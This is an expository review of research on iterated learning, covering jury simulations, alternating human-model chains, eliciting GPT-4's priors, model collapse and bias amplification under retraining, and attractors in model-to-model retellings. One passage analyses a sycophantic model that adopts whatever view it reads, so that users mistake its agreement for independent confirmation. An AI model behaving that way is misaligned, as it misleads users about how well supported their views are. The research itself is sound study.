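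In a jury of sheep, a vote for the plaintiff is followed by one for the defendant 7% of the time, and the reverse happens 14% of the time. In the long run, switches in the two directions must be equally frequent, so 67% of the votes favour the plaintiff, not 60%, even though every sheep samples and has the same prior of 0.6. The jury is also unanimous far more often than it would be if the jurors voted independently. All twelve choose the plaintiff about 27% of the time, compared with 0.2% if each did so independently with probability 0.6.

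Navarro and colleagues explain this as double counting. The trial shapes a juror's own opinion, then influences the juror again through a neighbour's vote, which rests on the same testimony. The sheep treat that vote as new evidence, so jurors who are individually too unsure of themselves become overconfident as a group. People who consult a model that learned from their own community's writing could make the same mistake.

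Double counting raises the figure to 67% only because the sheep overestimate how often votes are wrong. They assume that one vote in ten is wrong, but every juror here writes down the side he or she has chosen. If one juror in ten did write down the wrong side by accident, the sheep would still count the trial twice, but they would choose the plaintiff 60% of the time in the long run, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem requires.

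In the simulation, a jury with equal numbers of sheep and goats settled at 43%, although its average prior was 50%. The goats voted exactly as they would have alone, and the sheep moved towards them. (With the article's trust of 0.9, the equations give 45% for a random mixture. An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017), used a trust of 0.95, which does give 43%.) The sheep produce the more lopsided outcome on their own, so we could not tell which kind of juror prevails in a mixed jury from how each votes among its own kind.

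### Australians, Americans and a drunken friend

To test the idea with people, Navarro and colleagues needed two groups with very different priors, so they asked Americans and Australians who would win the 2016 Australian election. The four options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the main parties, John Howard, a retired Australian prime minister, and Gordon Brown, a retired British one. On average, 38 Americans gave the four men nearly equal probabilities, between 21% and 29%, while 42 Australians gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35%.

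Another 320 people answered after imagining advice from a friend in a bar who follows Australian politics closely but has had several drinks. The friend recommended one of the four names, which the experimenters chose at random. About 60% of the Americans followed the recommendation. The Australians mostly chose Turnbull, whatever the friend had said.

The researchers then built chains from these answers by taking one person's answer, picking someone at random from those who had received that name as advice, taking that person's answer, and so on. In a chain of only Americans, 42% of answers were Brown and 30% were Turnbull. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up between 10% and 20% of the chain. In a chain that was 90% Australian, the remaining Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time. The Australians' answers changed much less as the mixture varied.

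The answers came from real people, but nobody took part in an actual chain, and the groups differed in more than nationality. The Australians were students with an average age of about 20, and the Americans were online workers with an average age of about 37. The chain of Americans also gave Brown 42%, while the Americans themselves had stated 23%, so their stated probabilities may not have captured the prior they used when they took advice. The difference in influence between the groups is still clear.

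The Americans also gave better answers because they had heard the Australians, who were hard to sway because they knew who was standing. But a person or a model can hold a value just as firmly without knowing anything that others don't. Navarro and colleagues point out that people have a reason to seem surer than they are, because "strong biases are better than weak ones" for influence, as opposed to accuracy.

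### People and a model taking turns

An alternating chain is one in which people and AI models take turns as the learner. A person reads a model's verdicts and writes some of their own, the model reads those and answers, another person reads the answers, and so on. Suppose that the model learns only in context, so that its prior is the same at every turn. Let H and A be the long-run averages of what the people and the model produce, with the subscripts H and A marking each side's prior mean and its weight *w*. Then

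H = (1 − w_H) m_H + w_H A

A = (1 − w_A) m_A + w_A H.

Solving the two equations and averaging H and A gives a number between the people's prior mean and the model's. The model's share in it is

(1 − w_A)(1 + w_H) / [2(1 − w_A w_H)],

and the people's share is the rest. The model gains influence in two ways, by moving little when it reads what people wrote (a small w_A) and by having readers who move a lot when they read its answers (a large w_H).

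For example, the number could be the share of verdicts that favour keeping a promise. Suppose people's prior mean is 0.6, the model's is 0.2, and each side reads ten verdicts per turn. The prior strengths in the table are invented, since estimating them for real people and models is a separate problem.

| Strength of people's prior | Strength of model's prior | People's average | Model's average | Overall average | Model's share |
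|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 36% |

In the first row, w_H is 0.5 and w_A is 0.25. The model's prior is three times as strong as the people's, but its share is less than twice theirs, because with only ten verdicts per turn both sides rely heavily on their priors. People favour keeping the promise 43% of the time instead of 60%, and the model does so 26% of the time instead of 20%. Swapping the prior strengths, as in the last row, raises the overall average from 0.34 to 0.46.

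When the strengths are equal, each side counts for half of the overall average, whatever the strength. The two sides' own averages are further apart when both strengths are high. If both were 30, people would average 0.52 and the model 0.28, and the overall average would still be 0.40.

The chain's starting point quickly loses influence. Each full round of one person and one model multiplies the remaining distance from the long-run average by w_H × w_A. This product is 0.125 in the first row, so less than 2% of the original distance is left after two rounds. If the first verdicts came from an unusually principled person, they would hardly matter by the third round.

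A sycophantic model, the opposite extreme from a stubborn one, adopts whatever view it reads. Its w_A is 1 and its share is zero, so the chain settles at the people's prior mean. It would add nothing of its own to people's values, but users who mistook its agreement for an independent opinion would become more convinced of their views.

The two sides also need not read equal amounts. A person may see ten of the model's answers, while the model has a thousand human verdicts in its prompt. With a prior strength of 30, the model's w_A is 1000/1030, or 0.97, and the model's share drops from 64% to about 4%. The result depends on how strong each side's prior is compared with the amount it reads, so a model with a strong prior can still be easy to influence if people give it enough text.

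Most people also learn from other people between conversations with a model. If *k* people in a row learn from each other before the model's next turn, their displacement from their prior mean caused by the model is multiplied by w_H at each link, or by w_H to the power *k* in total. With the numbers in the first row and three people between model turns, the people average about 0.45, 0.52 and 0.56 in order, so the last is most of the way back to the prior mean of 0.6. People with weak priors recover more slowly. If their prior strength were 2 instead of 10, w_H would be 0.83, and 40% of the displacement would remain after five people.

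The same arithmetic applies to one person among several models. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a participant and AI agents plan, write, review and revise a piece of writing. The participant takes one of the four steps and the agents take the other three. If all four were ordinary links with a w_A of 0.25, the influence of a person at the first step would shrink to under 2% by the end, while a person at the last step would lose none. But the formula probably undervalues the planner, because it assumes that each learner reconsiders everything, and the later agents have no reason to reopen what the plan has settled.

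### Changing priors, shared models and chosen teachers

The calculation assumes that both priors stay fixed, but retraining can change the model's prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats training models on earlier models' output as iterated learning in its own right, with each retraining as a link in the chain. It argues that the iterated learning framework applies even if learners don't follow Bayes' rule, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough.

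Suppose a developer waits until the chain in the first row of the table has settled, then retrains the model on what people have written. If this moves the model's prior mean halfway from 0.2 to the people's average of 0.43, the new prior mean is 0.31. That raises the people's average, so the next retraining moves the model's prior mean further, and after five retrainings it is about 0.53. If the retraining continues, the prior mean ends up at 0.6, and nothing remains of the model's original leaning.

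This outcome depends on people's priors staying fixed. If the developer trains every new model towards the same written principles, while children form their priors from the model's answers, everyone ends up at 0.2 by the same reasoning. If both priors move, they meet somewhere in between, depending on how fast each one moves. Over many retrainings, whether something keeps a prior fixed from one generation to the next may matter more than how strong it is within a single conversation.

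A single chain also leaves out that one model talks to millions of people at once. For a value that comes in degrees, this need not change the average. Someone who pools verdicts from several sources to learn how common each one is will move towards the average of those sources, as the formula assumes. But separate teachers make independent errors, which tend to cancel out across a population, whereas an odd answer from a widely used model can reach all of its users.

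Values that people treat as either right or wrong behave differently, like the competing languages in Smith's model. Even with only two teachers per learner, each supplying two utterances, a language with a prior of 0.6 grows from half of the population to 96%. Someone who hears from one friend and one chatbot also has two teachers, so the view that is already more common could spread well beyond the share that the alternating formula predicts.

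Finally, people can choose whom to listen to. Perfors and Navarro (2019), in *Why do echo chambers form?*, simulated groups of 6 or 18 learners, each with a belief that could vary along two dimensions. In every round, each learner picked another to learn from, favouring those it trusted, and shifted its belief towards what it heard. It also came to trust others more when what they said fitted its own belief. When the initial beliefs were far enough apart, the groups usually split into camps that trusted their own members and ignored everyone else.

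When learners brought up the disputed subject a quarter of the time or less, mistrust nearly vanished, but their beliefs about the subject drifted further apart. A small amount of information from a source everyone trusted prevented the split. It made a large difference at 2% of what learners heard, and at about 4% all the learners trusted one another.

A user who finds a chatbot's moral verdicts absurd can likewise stop asking or switch to a chatbot with more agreeable answers. A model that doesn't adjust its values then loses users instead of pulling the chain toward those values, and the population may divide into groups that each share values with a different model. A trusted common source could keep such groups in agreement on questions of fact, but it is unclear what source everyone would accept on questions of value.

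## Whether language models behave like the learners in the theorem

The calculations for alternating chains assumed that a language model has a prior and combines it with the text it receives. But engineers don't write a prior into a model. Training sets billions of weights that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next word, and only experiments can show whether the result behaves like a Bayesian learner. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, introduced a way to test this. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts that a chain of identical sampling learners will settle at their shared prior. One model with fixed weights can serve as every learner in such a chain, so if it is a sampling learner, making it learn repeatedly from its own last answer should reveal its prior.

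### GPT-4 learning from its own answers

In one task, the prompt gives a man's current age and asks GPT-4 what age he will live to. Suppose he is 20 and the model answers 65. A program then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and puts it in a fresh prompt. If the model answers 78, the program picks an age between 1 and 78, and so on. The model cannot see its earlier answers, so each prompt acts as a new learner that receives only an age from the previous one. The program gives every age in the range an equal chance because someone who meets a man at a random point in his life is equally likely to meet him at any age he lives through.

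Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the program chooses each next word, to 1. At this setting, the program draws each word with exactly the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the likelier words more strongly.

The lifespan chains began from an imaginary lifespan of 150 years, but Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains had settled by the second step. The chains for cake baking times took three steps, those for film running times five, those for pharaohs' reigns eight and those for film takings eleven. That left only one more step to confirm that the film takings chains had stopped changing.

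Zhu and Griffiths checked one recovered prior against other judgements by the same model. They told GPT-4 how often a gene was active in DNA fragments with and without a protein, and asked it to estimate how strongly the protein affected the gene. After recovering a prior from chains of these estimates, they asked GPT-4 about samples of different sizes and tried to predict its answers with Bayes' rule. When the protein activated the gene, predictions from the recovered prior had a typical error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. A uniform prior, which treats every strength as equally likely, gave 0.21, and a prior based on earlier research with people gave 0.25. When the protein suppressed the gene, the errors were 0.27, 0.26 and 0.29, in the same order. The recovered prior matched the variation in GPT-4's answers somewhat better in both cases, but its advantage over the uniform prior was small.

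The comparison with people was looser, because the human results were available only as published graphs and the researchers compared the shapes by eye. The peaks matched for all six everyday quantities. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors often varied less than people's. GPT-4 and people also differed on the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they imagine modern lifespans. GPT-4's expectations were closer to the historical record, so a model trained on human writing does not necessarily share a typical person's expectations.

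In these chains, the model only supplies answers, and a program produces the data for the next link. If GPT-4's assumptions about how the data are produced differ from how the program produces them, the theorem no longer guarantees that the chain will converge to GPT-4's prior. A model's answers may also be inconsistent with any single prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* describes a related procedure that redraws one unknown at a time from a model's probabilities given the others, and finds that the procedure settles on a compromise between those probabilities. This compromise may be useful, but it need not match a prior the model had before the chain began.

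### False priors

GPT-4 produced odd results for coin flips. The model read the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred, and a program used that prediction to generate the next ten flips. By the twelfth step, most chains were close to all heads or all tails. If these results reflected GPT-4's prior, that prior would put nearly all its probability on coins that land the same way every time.

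Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives varied answers only if the model spreads its probability over several of them. If a model given "three heads out of ten" puts almost all its probability on "30", the sampled answer will be "30" nearly every time. The model is then copying the proportion in its prompt, and copying alone is enough to produce the same pattern.

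To see why, let *x* be the number of heads in one set of ten flips. A copying model predicts 10*x* heads out of a hundred, so the program makes the next ten flips with a probability of *x*/10 for heads. The expected number of heads in the new set is 10 × *x*/10 = *x*. The actual number varies by chance until a set comes out all heads or all tails, and every later set then matches it. Since the expected number never changes, a chain that starts with three heads out of ten has a 30% chance of ending at all heads and a 70% chance of ending at all tails. A chain that starts with five heads has about a 60% chance of reaching one of these ends within 12 steps.

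Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior", because it comes from the procedure and the starting value. They propose a simple test, which is to start chains from different values and compare where they end. Sampling learners should reach the same distribution from any reasonable start, whereas copiers will end at all heads more often if they start with more heads. (The settling times that Zhu and Griffiths report would not reveal the problem. They list the coin chains as settled after one step, although they describe a gradual drift to the extremes. The statistical test they used for the causal chains looks for values that have become generally higher or lower, so it could miss an even spread in both directions.)

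Cui and Yu tested six models. GPT-4o mini copied its input, and the share of its chains that ended at all heads matched the starting proportion of heads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, as sampling learners should, and none of these distributions had peaks at both ends. The two Claude models' distributions centred on 50% heads, while Llama's leaned towards few heads. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave the zero-heads end but not the all-heads end. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern, always ending at zero heads.

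On the lifespan task, all six models reached similar distributions from every starting point. A pure copier would have answered with the man's current age, because that lifespan makes meeting him at that age most likely. The models clearly drew on some knowledge of how long people live. A model can therefore behave like a copier on one question and rely heavily on a prior on another, so a test with coins cannot show how it will treat promises. All six models date from 2024, and none is the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used.

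A model that fails the test is not a sampling learner, but a model can pass without being one, as GPT-4o's results suggest. Suppose a learner's prior averages 50% heads, with the strength of ten imagined flips, and it always reports its best estimate instead of drawing one at random. The answers in its chains will eventually stop depending on the starting point, but their standard deviation will be about 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for the prior. The recovered prior will have the right average but be much too narrow, which could partly explain why GPT-4's priors looked less variable than people's.

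Whether a model samples or reports its best estimate matters a great deal for values that it either holds or doesn't, as the two-value example showed. It hardly matters for values that come in degrees, because the formulas for alternating chains use only the average.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also provides some direct evidence about how models weigh new information. In simple cases, models given sequences of biased coin flips adjusted their probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The paper suggests that poor performance in more complex settings may come from poor priors rather than faulty updating. This supports the idea of a prior strength for models, although a model could update by the right amount and still give the single best answer every time.

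### The missing moral prior

Searches turn up no study that has used iterated in-context learning to recover a model's moral or political prior. One obstacle is that models decline some questions. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4 usually refused to predict election results, court cases and other sensitive events. They had more success asking indirectly, with prompts that gave the year of one development, such as human-level AI, and asked for the year of the next. These chains gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. If a model answered some moral questions and declined others, a chain could recover its prior only on the ones it answered.

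Choosing what to ask the model is also harder with values. An experimenter could show a model ten verdicts on the laptop dilemma, ask how many of the next hundred residents would favour keeping the promise, and draw ten new verdicts from its answer. That chain would recover the model's predictions about what people think. To recover the model's own leaning, the experimenter would need to ask what the seller should do and pass on its verdicts. A model might advise keeping the promise while predicting that most people would take the $300, so the two chains could end far apart.

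The closest existing work is on stereotypes. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) inferred a model's prior without running a chain. They recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer over many questions, then looked for the single distribution that best explained them all. To test the method, they showed three small models random letters and asked how many places along the alphabet someone had shifted each letter to encode a message. There was no message, so any preference had to come from the model. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a shift of three, perhaps because that is the shift used in the traditional Caesar cipher.

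The researchers then used questions about people that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. A question might ask which of two people struggles with technology when the text gives only their ages. One answer fits a stereotype, another goes against it, and the third is "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar scores on a standard measure of bias for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown", and the rest leaned towards the stereotype. On disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and divided the rest between the other two answers. A single score for a moral leaning could similarly fail to show whether a model strongly favours one view or usually gives none.

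This method uses the probabilities themselves, so it avoids the problem that Cui and Yu identified with models that almost always give the same answer. However, Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose questions that contain no evidence. Their results show what a model favours but not how much contrary evidence would change its answer, and the alternating formula needs both.

### Learning that changes the weights

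Prompting does not change a model's weights, so an experimenter can rerun the same chain and expect the same outcome. Developers also train models on text from earlier models, and Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that iterated learning describes both prompting and this kind of training. They divide each generation into three phases. A model first learns from its predecessor's output. A test or filter then rules out certain conclusions. Finally, the model picks the most probable remaining conclusion and generates data from it for the next model. In the terms used here, these models are maximising learners with a shared prior.

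Ren and colleagues argue that after enough generations, nearly all the probability will fall on one conclusion, a peak of the prior among the conclusions that pass the filter. They extend the argument to retraining because, they say, most retraining methods make a model more likely to produce text like its predecessor's, and so favour whatever conclusions would generate that text.

Maximising learners don't always produce a result this strong. In the two-value example, maximising learners with a prior of 0.7 for A kept switching between the values, and how often they held A depended on how many verdicts each one heard. Chance variation in small samples can keep a chain from settling on one conclusion, so amplification is best understood as a tendency whose strength depends on the bottleneck.

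The experiments show this tendency. In the first, models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku had to work out which of five objects could turn on a light. Each model read a few examples, stated a rule and generated examples for the next generation. Over the generations, nearly all the probability gathered on one of the 243 possible rules. The researchers also planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn the screen off after the experiment, which made models more likely to conclude that the screen did not turn on the light. They tested six prompts that planted this bias to different degrees. When the examples gave only weak evidence, five of the six prompts led to nearly all the probability being on the screen being "off".

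They then added a filter, in which a program checked each rule against the eight original examples and the model revised the rule. Depending on the model, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight examples without the filter and 6.5 to 7.7 with it. But the planted bias survived. The share of chains that ended with the screen "off" did not fall in any of the four models, and it rose from 80% to 100% in one version of GPT-3.5. The original examples fitted the rule equally well with or without the bias, so the filter could not detect it. If developers select training text for accuracy alone, a moral leaning that contradicts no facts could likewise persist and grow.

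A filter that targets the bias itself can have a large effect. Ren and colleagues had a model make up acronyms, generation after generation. Models tend to produce common words. In a chain that began with four common words among 20 acronyms, the share of common words rose to 94%. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the share ended at 25%.

In their last experiment, each round changed the weights of Llama 2 7B. The model wrote several answers to a question, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training made Llama more likely to give the best answer and less likely to give the worst. Its answers grew longer from round to round. Instructing the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without much loss of helpfulness, but a stricter instruction made the answers less helpful. The ranking model may have favored long answers from the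 start, in which case the growth came from the selection rather than from Llama's prior.

### Ten generations of retraining

Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on model-written text, which lose rare words and ideas first. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tests whether iterated learning can explain the details. The researchers used two models with seven billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral. In each generation, the current model continued 50,000 passages from short openings, and the next model trained on the resulting text. Each new model started from the same original weights rather than its predecessor's, so the prior stayed the same, as it does in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, and only the text changed between generations.

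The main measure was compositionality, defined here as the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar grammatical forms. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another raise the score if both put the giver, the gift and the recipient in the same order. The table gives the results for Llama 2.

| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
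|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The researchers explain the rise and fall by the two pressures that Kirby's work identified. Learning favours simple patterns, which makes language more regular at first, but if nothing requires the text to communicate, simplification eventually removes useful distinctions too. Ren and colleagues' theory predicts only steady amplification, not a rise followed by a fall. The artificially regular text also showed a rise, though a slight one, which is some evidence that the early rise doesn't just reflect the removal of noise.

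Under the quality filter, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether it kept its meaning when summarized. The top 70% went on to the next generation. Keeping a random 70% gave 0.33 at generation 10, about the same as no filter, so the benefit came from selecting for quality rather than from discarding text.

The two unfiltered chains ended close together, at 0.31 and 0.33, as they should if both were approaching the same prior. But the score for ordinary text was still falling, from 0.38 at generation 7, so ten generations were too few to show where that chain would settle.

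Rare forms disappeared first. By generation 10, the rarest quarter of the grammatical constructions had kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" as the past tense by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context lasted about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine. The sampling settings probably contributed to these losses, because the researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words. These settings put the models somewhere between sampling and maximising learners.

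Rare moral views could be vulnerable in the same way. A developer who wanted to preserve them would have to check for them separately, because text can still work well for question answering and summarization after it has lost a minority's view of what relatives owe each other.

### When the prior itself moves

If each model starts from its predecessor's weights, the learners no longer share a prior and the theorem does not apply. Nothing then pulls the chain back to where it began, but the chain need not drift in any particular direction. If an ideal Bayesian learner trained on its own random output, its beliefs would, on average, stay the same, because each output would appear with the probability the learner had assigned to it. A consistent drift needs another cause, such as sampling at a low temperature, imperfect training or filtering of the output.

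Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a chain of this kind with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and short professional biographies. They measured the gap between men and women in how well the model recognised a person's profession, with a higher score meaning a bigger gap. Training on human-written biographies first raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2. The researchers then trained the model for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. When each biography began with the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written one, which is a large part of such a short text, the score rose to 19.4. When the model instead saw three human-written examples and wrote a whole biography, the score reached 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth.

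That fall is probably not a recovery, because over the same five rounds the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge dropped from 42% to 25%, about chance with four options. The model also became worse at recognising professions in general. Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias grew before the usual warning signs appeared. The first round supports them, since the gender gap widened in both versions while general knowledge hardly changed in one of them. Over longer runs, the growth of bias and the loss of ability are hard to separate. Most of the stereotypes were already in the human text, so the experiment shows retraining strengthening an existing leaning rather than creating a new one.

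Selecting the training text can make such chains more stable. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training on model-written examples tended to strengthen what a model already did well and weaken what it did badly. Improvement was steadier when they generated examples around the model's failures and chose among them according to its uncertainty. A developer training skills can check whether an answer is right, but whoever selects text for training values must decide which answers count as good.

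The two-value example shows roughly how much that choice could matter. Suppose an editor discards half of all verdicts for A before anyone hears them, and the speaker tries again until a verdict gets through. The learners don't know about the editor, so they interpret what they hear as before. With one verdict per link and a prior of 0.7 throughout, a chain of sampling learners now settles at 61% for A instead of 70%. It settles at 44% if the editor discards nine in ten of the verdicts for A, and at 37% if the editor discards all of them.

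Without an editor, a wider bottleneck slowed these learners' return to their prior but did not change where they ended. If an editor discards half the verdicts for A, however, letting each learner hear two verdicts instead of one lowers the final figure from 61% to 51%, because learners who hear more rely less on their prior and more on what the editor lets through. A model trains on billions of pages, so the people who select those pages have far more influence over it than an editor would have over learners who each hear one or two verdicts.

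## Stories and statements of value passed from model to model

Repeatedly asking GPT-4 about lifespans can recover its expectations about numbers, but people usually encounter values in stories and arguments. Whoever retells a story chooses what to keep, and can thereby favour one view of events without stating an opinion. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, studied such choices in the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, a GPT-3 model. They took their material from five earlier experiments on what people pass on and registered their predictions in advance.

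The researchers asked ChatGPT to shorten each story and told it that it could omit information. ChatGPT then summarised its own summary, and summarised the result again. The researchers ran five of these three-step chains per experiment and counted how much of each kind of content survived. In every experiment, ChatGPT kept more of the content that people had favoured.

| Favoured content | Compared with | Extra share kept (percentage points) |
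|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that go against them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Social information, such as an affair | Other information, such as oversleeping | 32 |
| Warnings of danger from a product | Other statements about the product | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented myths | Other details in the myths | 8 |

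In one story, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be either helping her or stealing it. The summaries mostly interpreted such ambiguous details negatively, as people had. If the story of the laptop sale were retold, the uncle's anger would probably stay in it longer than his earlier thanks.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these biases to the training text. People have long preferred to write down and repeat certain kinds of content, so a model can pick up the preference without having a human memory. One difference between ChatGPT and people fits this explanation. In human chains, details that went against stereotypes had an early advantage but later lost it, while in ChatGPT's summaries stereotypical details had the advantage from the first step.

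Most of the change came in the first summary, with little in the next two steps, so one summary was enough to reveal the biases. But each experiment ran for only three steps, so it could not show whether stories that start out very different would end up alike.

### Measuring an attractor

An attractor is a kind of content that chains drift towards from many starting points. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, developed a way to measure an attractor's position and strength. They passed 20 varied human-written texts down chains of fifty steps. Each chain used one model, which was told at every step either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran each combination of text, instruction and model five times, with six models in all, which made 1,800 chains. Programs scored the texts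 for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

For each model and instruction, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final score = I + s × initial score.

Putting the final score back into the formula predicts the score after another fifty steps. If the slope *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating this converges to a fixed point at I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s.

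Suppose two accounts of the laptop sale score 20 and 80 on a scale of support for keeping the promise, and after fifty retellings they score 44 and 56. The gap has shrunk from 60 points to 12, so *s* is 0.2 and *I* is 40. The attractor lies at 40 / 0.8 = 50 and has a strength of 0.8. If every retelling removed the same share of the remaining distance to the attractor, each would remove only about 3%, so a single retelling could look faithful even though the attractor is strong.

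All 72 combinations of model, instruction and text property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is easy to meet because any loss of information about the starting text tends to push the slope below one. A high strength also doesn't mean that the final texts resemble each other, since final scores scattered at random would give a slope of zero and a strength of 1. With the two Llama 3 models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values, but a straight line can only place the attractor at one point.

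It therefore helps to measure the spread of the end points too. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* measures it across five repeats of its unfiltered retraining chain. A measure of how much the repeats differed fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations, and their final compositionality scores all lay between 0.29 and 0.33. The researchers estimate from the slowing rate of change that the chain would cover 95% of the distance to its end point by generation 17.

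A chain may also never settle. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated rewriting as a Markov chain whose states are sentences. Griffiths and Kalish's convergence proof applies only if such a chain does not cycle with a fixed period. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing ended in such a cycle, alternating between two versions.

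In the experiments by Perez and colleagues, toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Attraction was strongest when models were told to continue a text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. The less an instruction requires a model to preserve the text's meaning, the more the model's own tendencies shape the output, much as they do when a bottleneck is narrow.

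The models differed in both the direction and the strength of the changes they made to texts. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. Comparing models on a single output could also mislead a developer choosing one for a long chain. On one task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic.

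Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. After the training, attraction seemed stronger for toxicity and weaker for reading difficulty. The researchers suggest that this training strengthens attractors where people share a clear preference and weakens them where preferences vary. If that also holds for values, the training would pull chains hardest on questions where raters agree, such as cruelty, and less on disputed ones, such as what people owe their relatives. This is a conjecture, because the comparison covered only two models.

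### Content, style and instruction

A chain of retellings can drift because the model is biased towards certain content, because it is biased towards a certain writing style, or because of the instruction it is given. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) provides the best evidence for separating these causes. Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and one instruction, to "share the important parts" with the next AI agent. They ran a hundred chains of a hundred steps for each text. In a final step, the model rewrote the result for a human reader. About 200 people per study then read either an original text or one that had been through the whole process.

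One way to test for a bias about content is to put rival arguments in the same text and see which survive. Ghafouri and Ferrara did this with disputes about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and about a controversial speaker at a university. Each text had a strong and a weak argument on each side. After a hundred steps, 25% of the key ideas in the strong arguments remained, compared with 14% of those in the weak ones. Arguments for and against survived about equally well, at 19% and 20%. When a text contained only one argument, the argument's strength made little difference to its survival.

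The model did not generally favour either side, but it did favour the more persuasive arguments when they competed with others. The weak arguments included the effect of denser housing on the environment and residents' right to a say in zoning. These are legitimate considerations that a reader at the end of the chain would be less likely to learn about.

Testing for a bias about style requires texts that say the same thing in different ways. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, with certainty ranging from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After being passed from model to model, all ten ended near 4.4. The gap between the cautious half and the confident half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.92 on Perez and colleagues' measure.

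A change of style can also remove moral content. Another text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data and explained that each involves trade-offs. On average, fewer than one of the three views was still recognisable in the final texts, and only 59% of them mentioned trade-offs. Many had turned the disagreement into a framework with key principles or numbered points. An automatic rating of how far the texts pushed one position rose only from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 5, so the chain mostly lost the information that people disagree, without settling the matter in favour of one view. The request to share only the important parts probably contributed.

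The effect of an instruction is clearest when the instruction changes partway through. In another experiment, five posts described leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each with a different emotion. An automatic judge identified the main emotion in the later versions.

| Original emotion | Same emotion after 100 steps | Same emotion after rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
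| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The post that expressed disgust condemned the old job in moral terms. By the hundredth step, 61% of its versions were mainly hopeful and 33% were mainly anxious. The instruction alone can't explain this shift, because anger and anxiety persisted in other posts under the same instruction. But a single new instruction then changed the anxious post far more than a hundred retellings had, making most of its versions hopeful. An attractor therefore depends on both the model and the instruction, so a chain run with one prompt may not show where the same model's retellings would end up under another.

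These results also seem to conflict with the negative bias that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found, but the two experiments measured different things. A summary can keep every unpleasant event in a story and still describe those events in a calmer or more hopeful tone. The experiments also used different models and instructions, so neither result shows that language models in general make stories darker or brighter.

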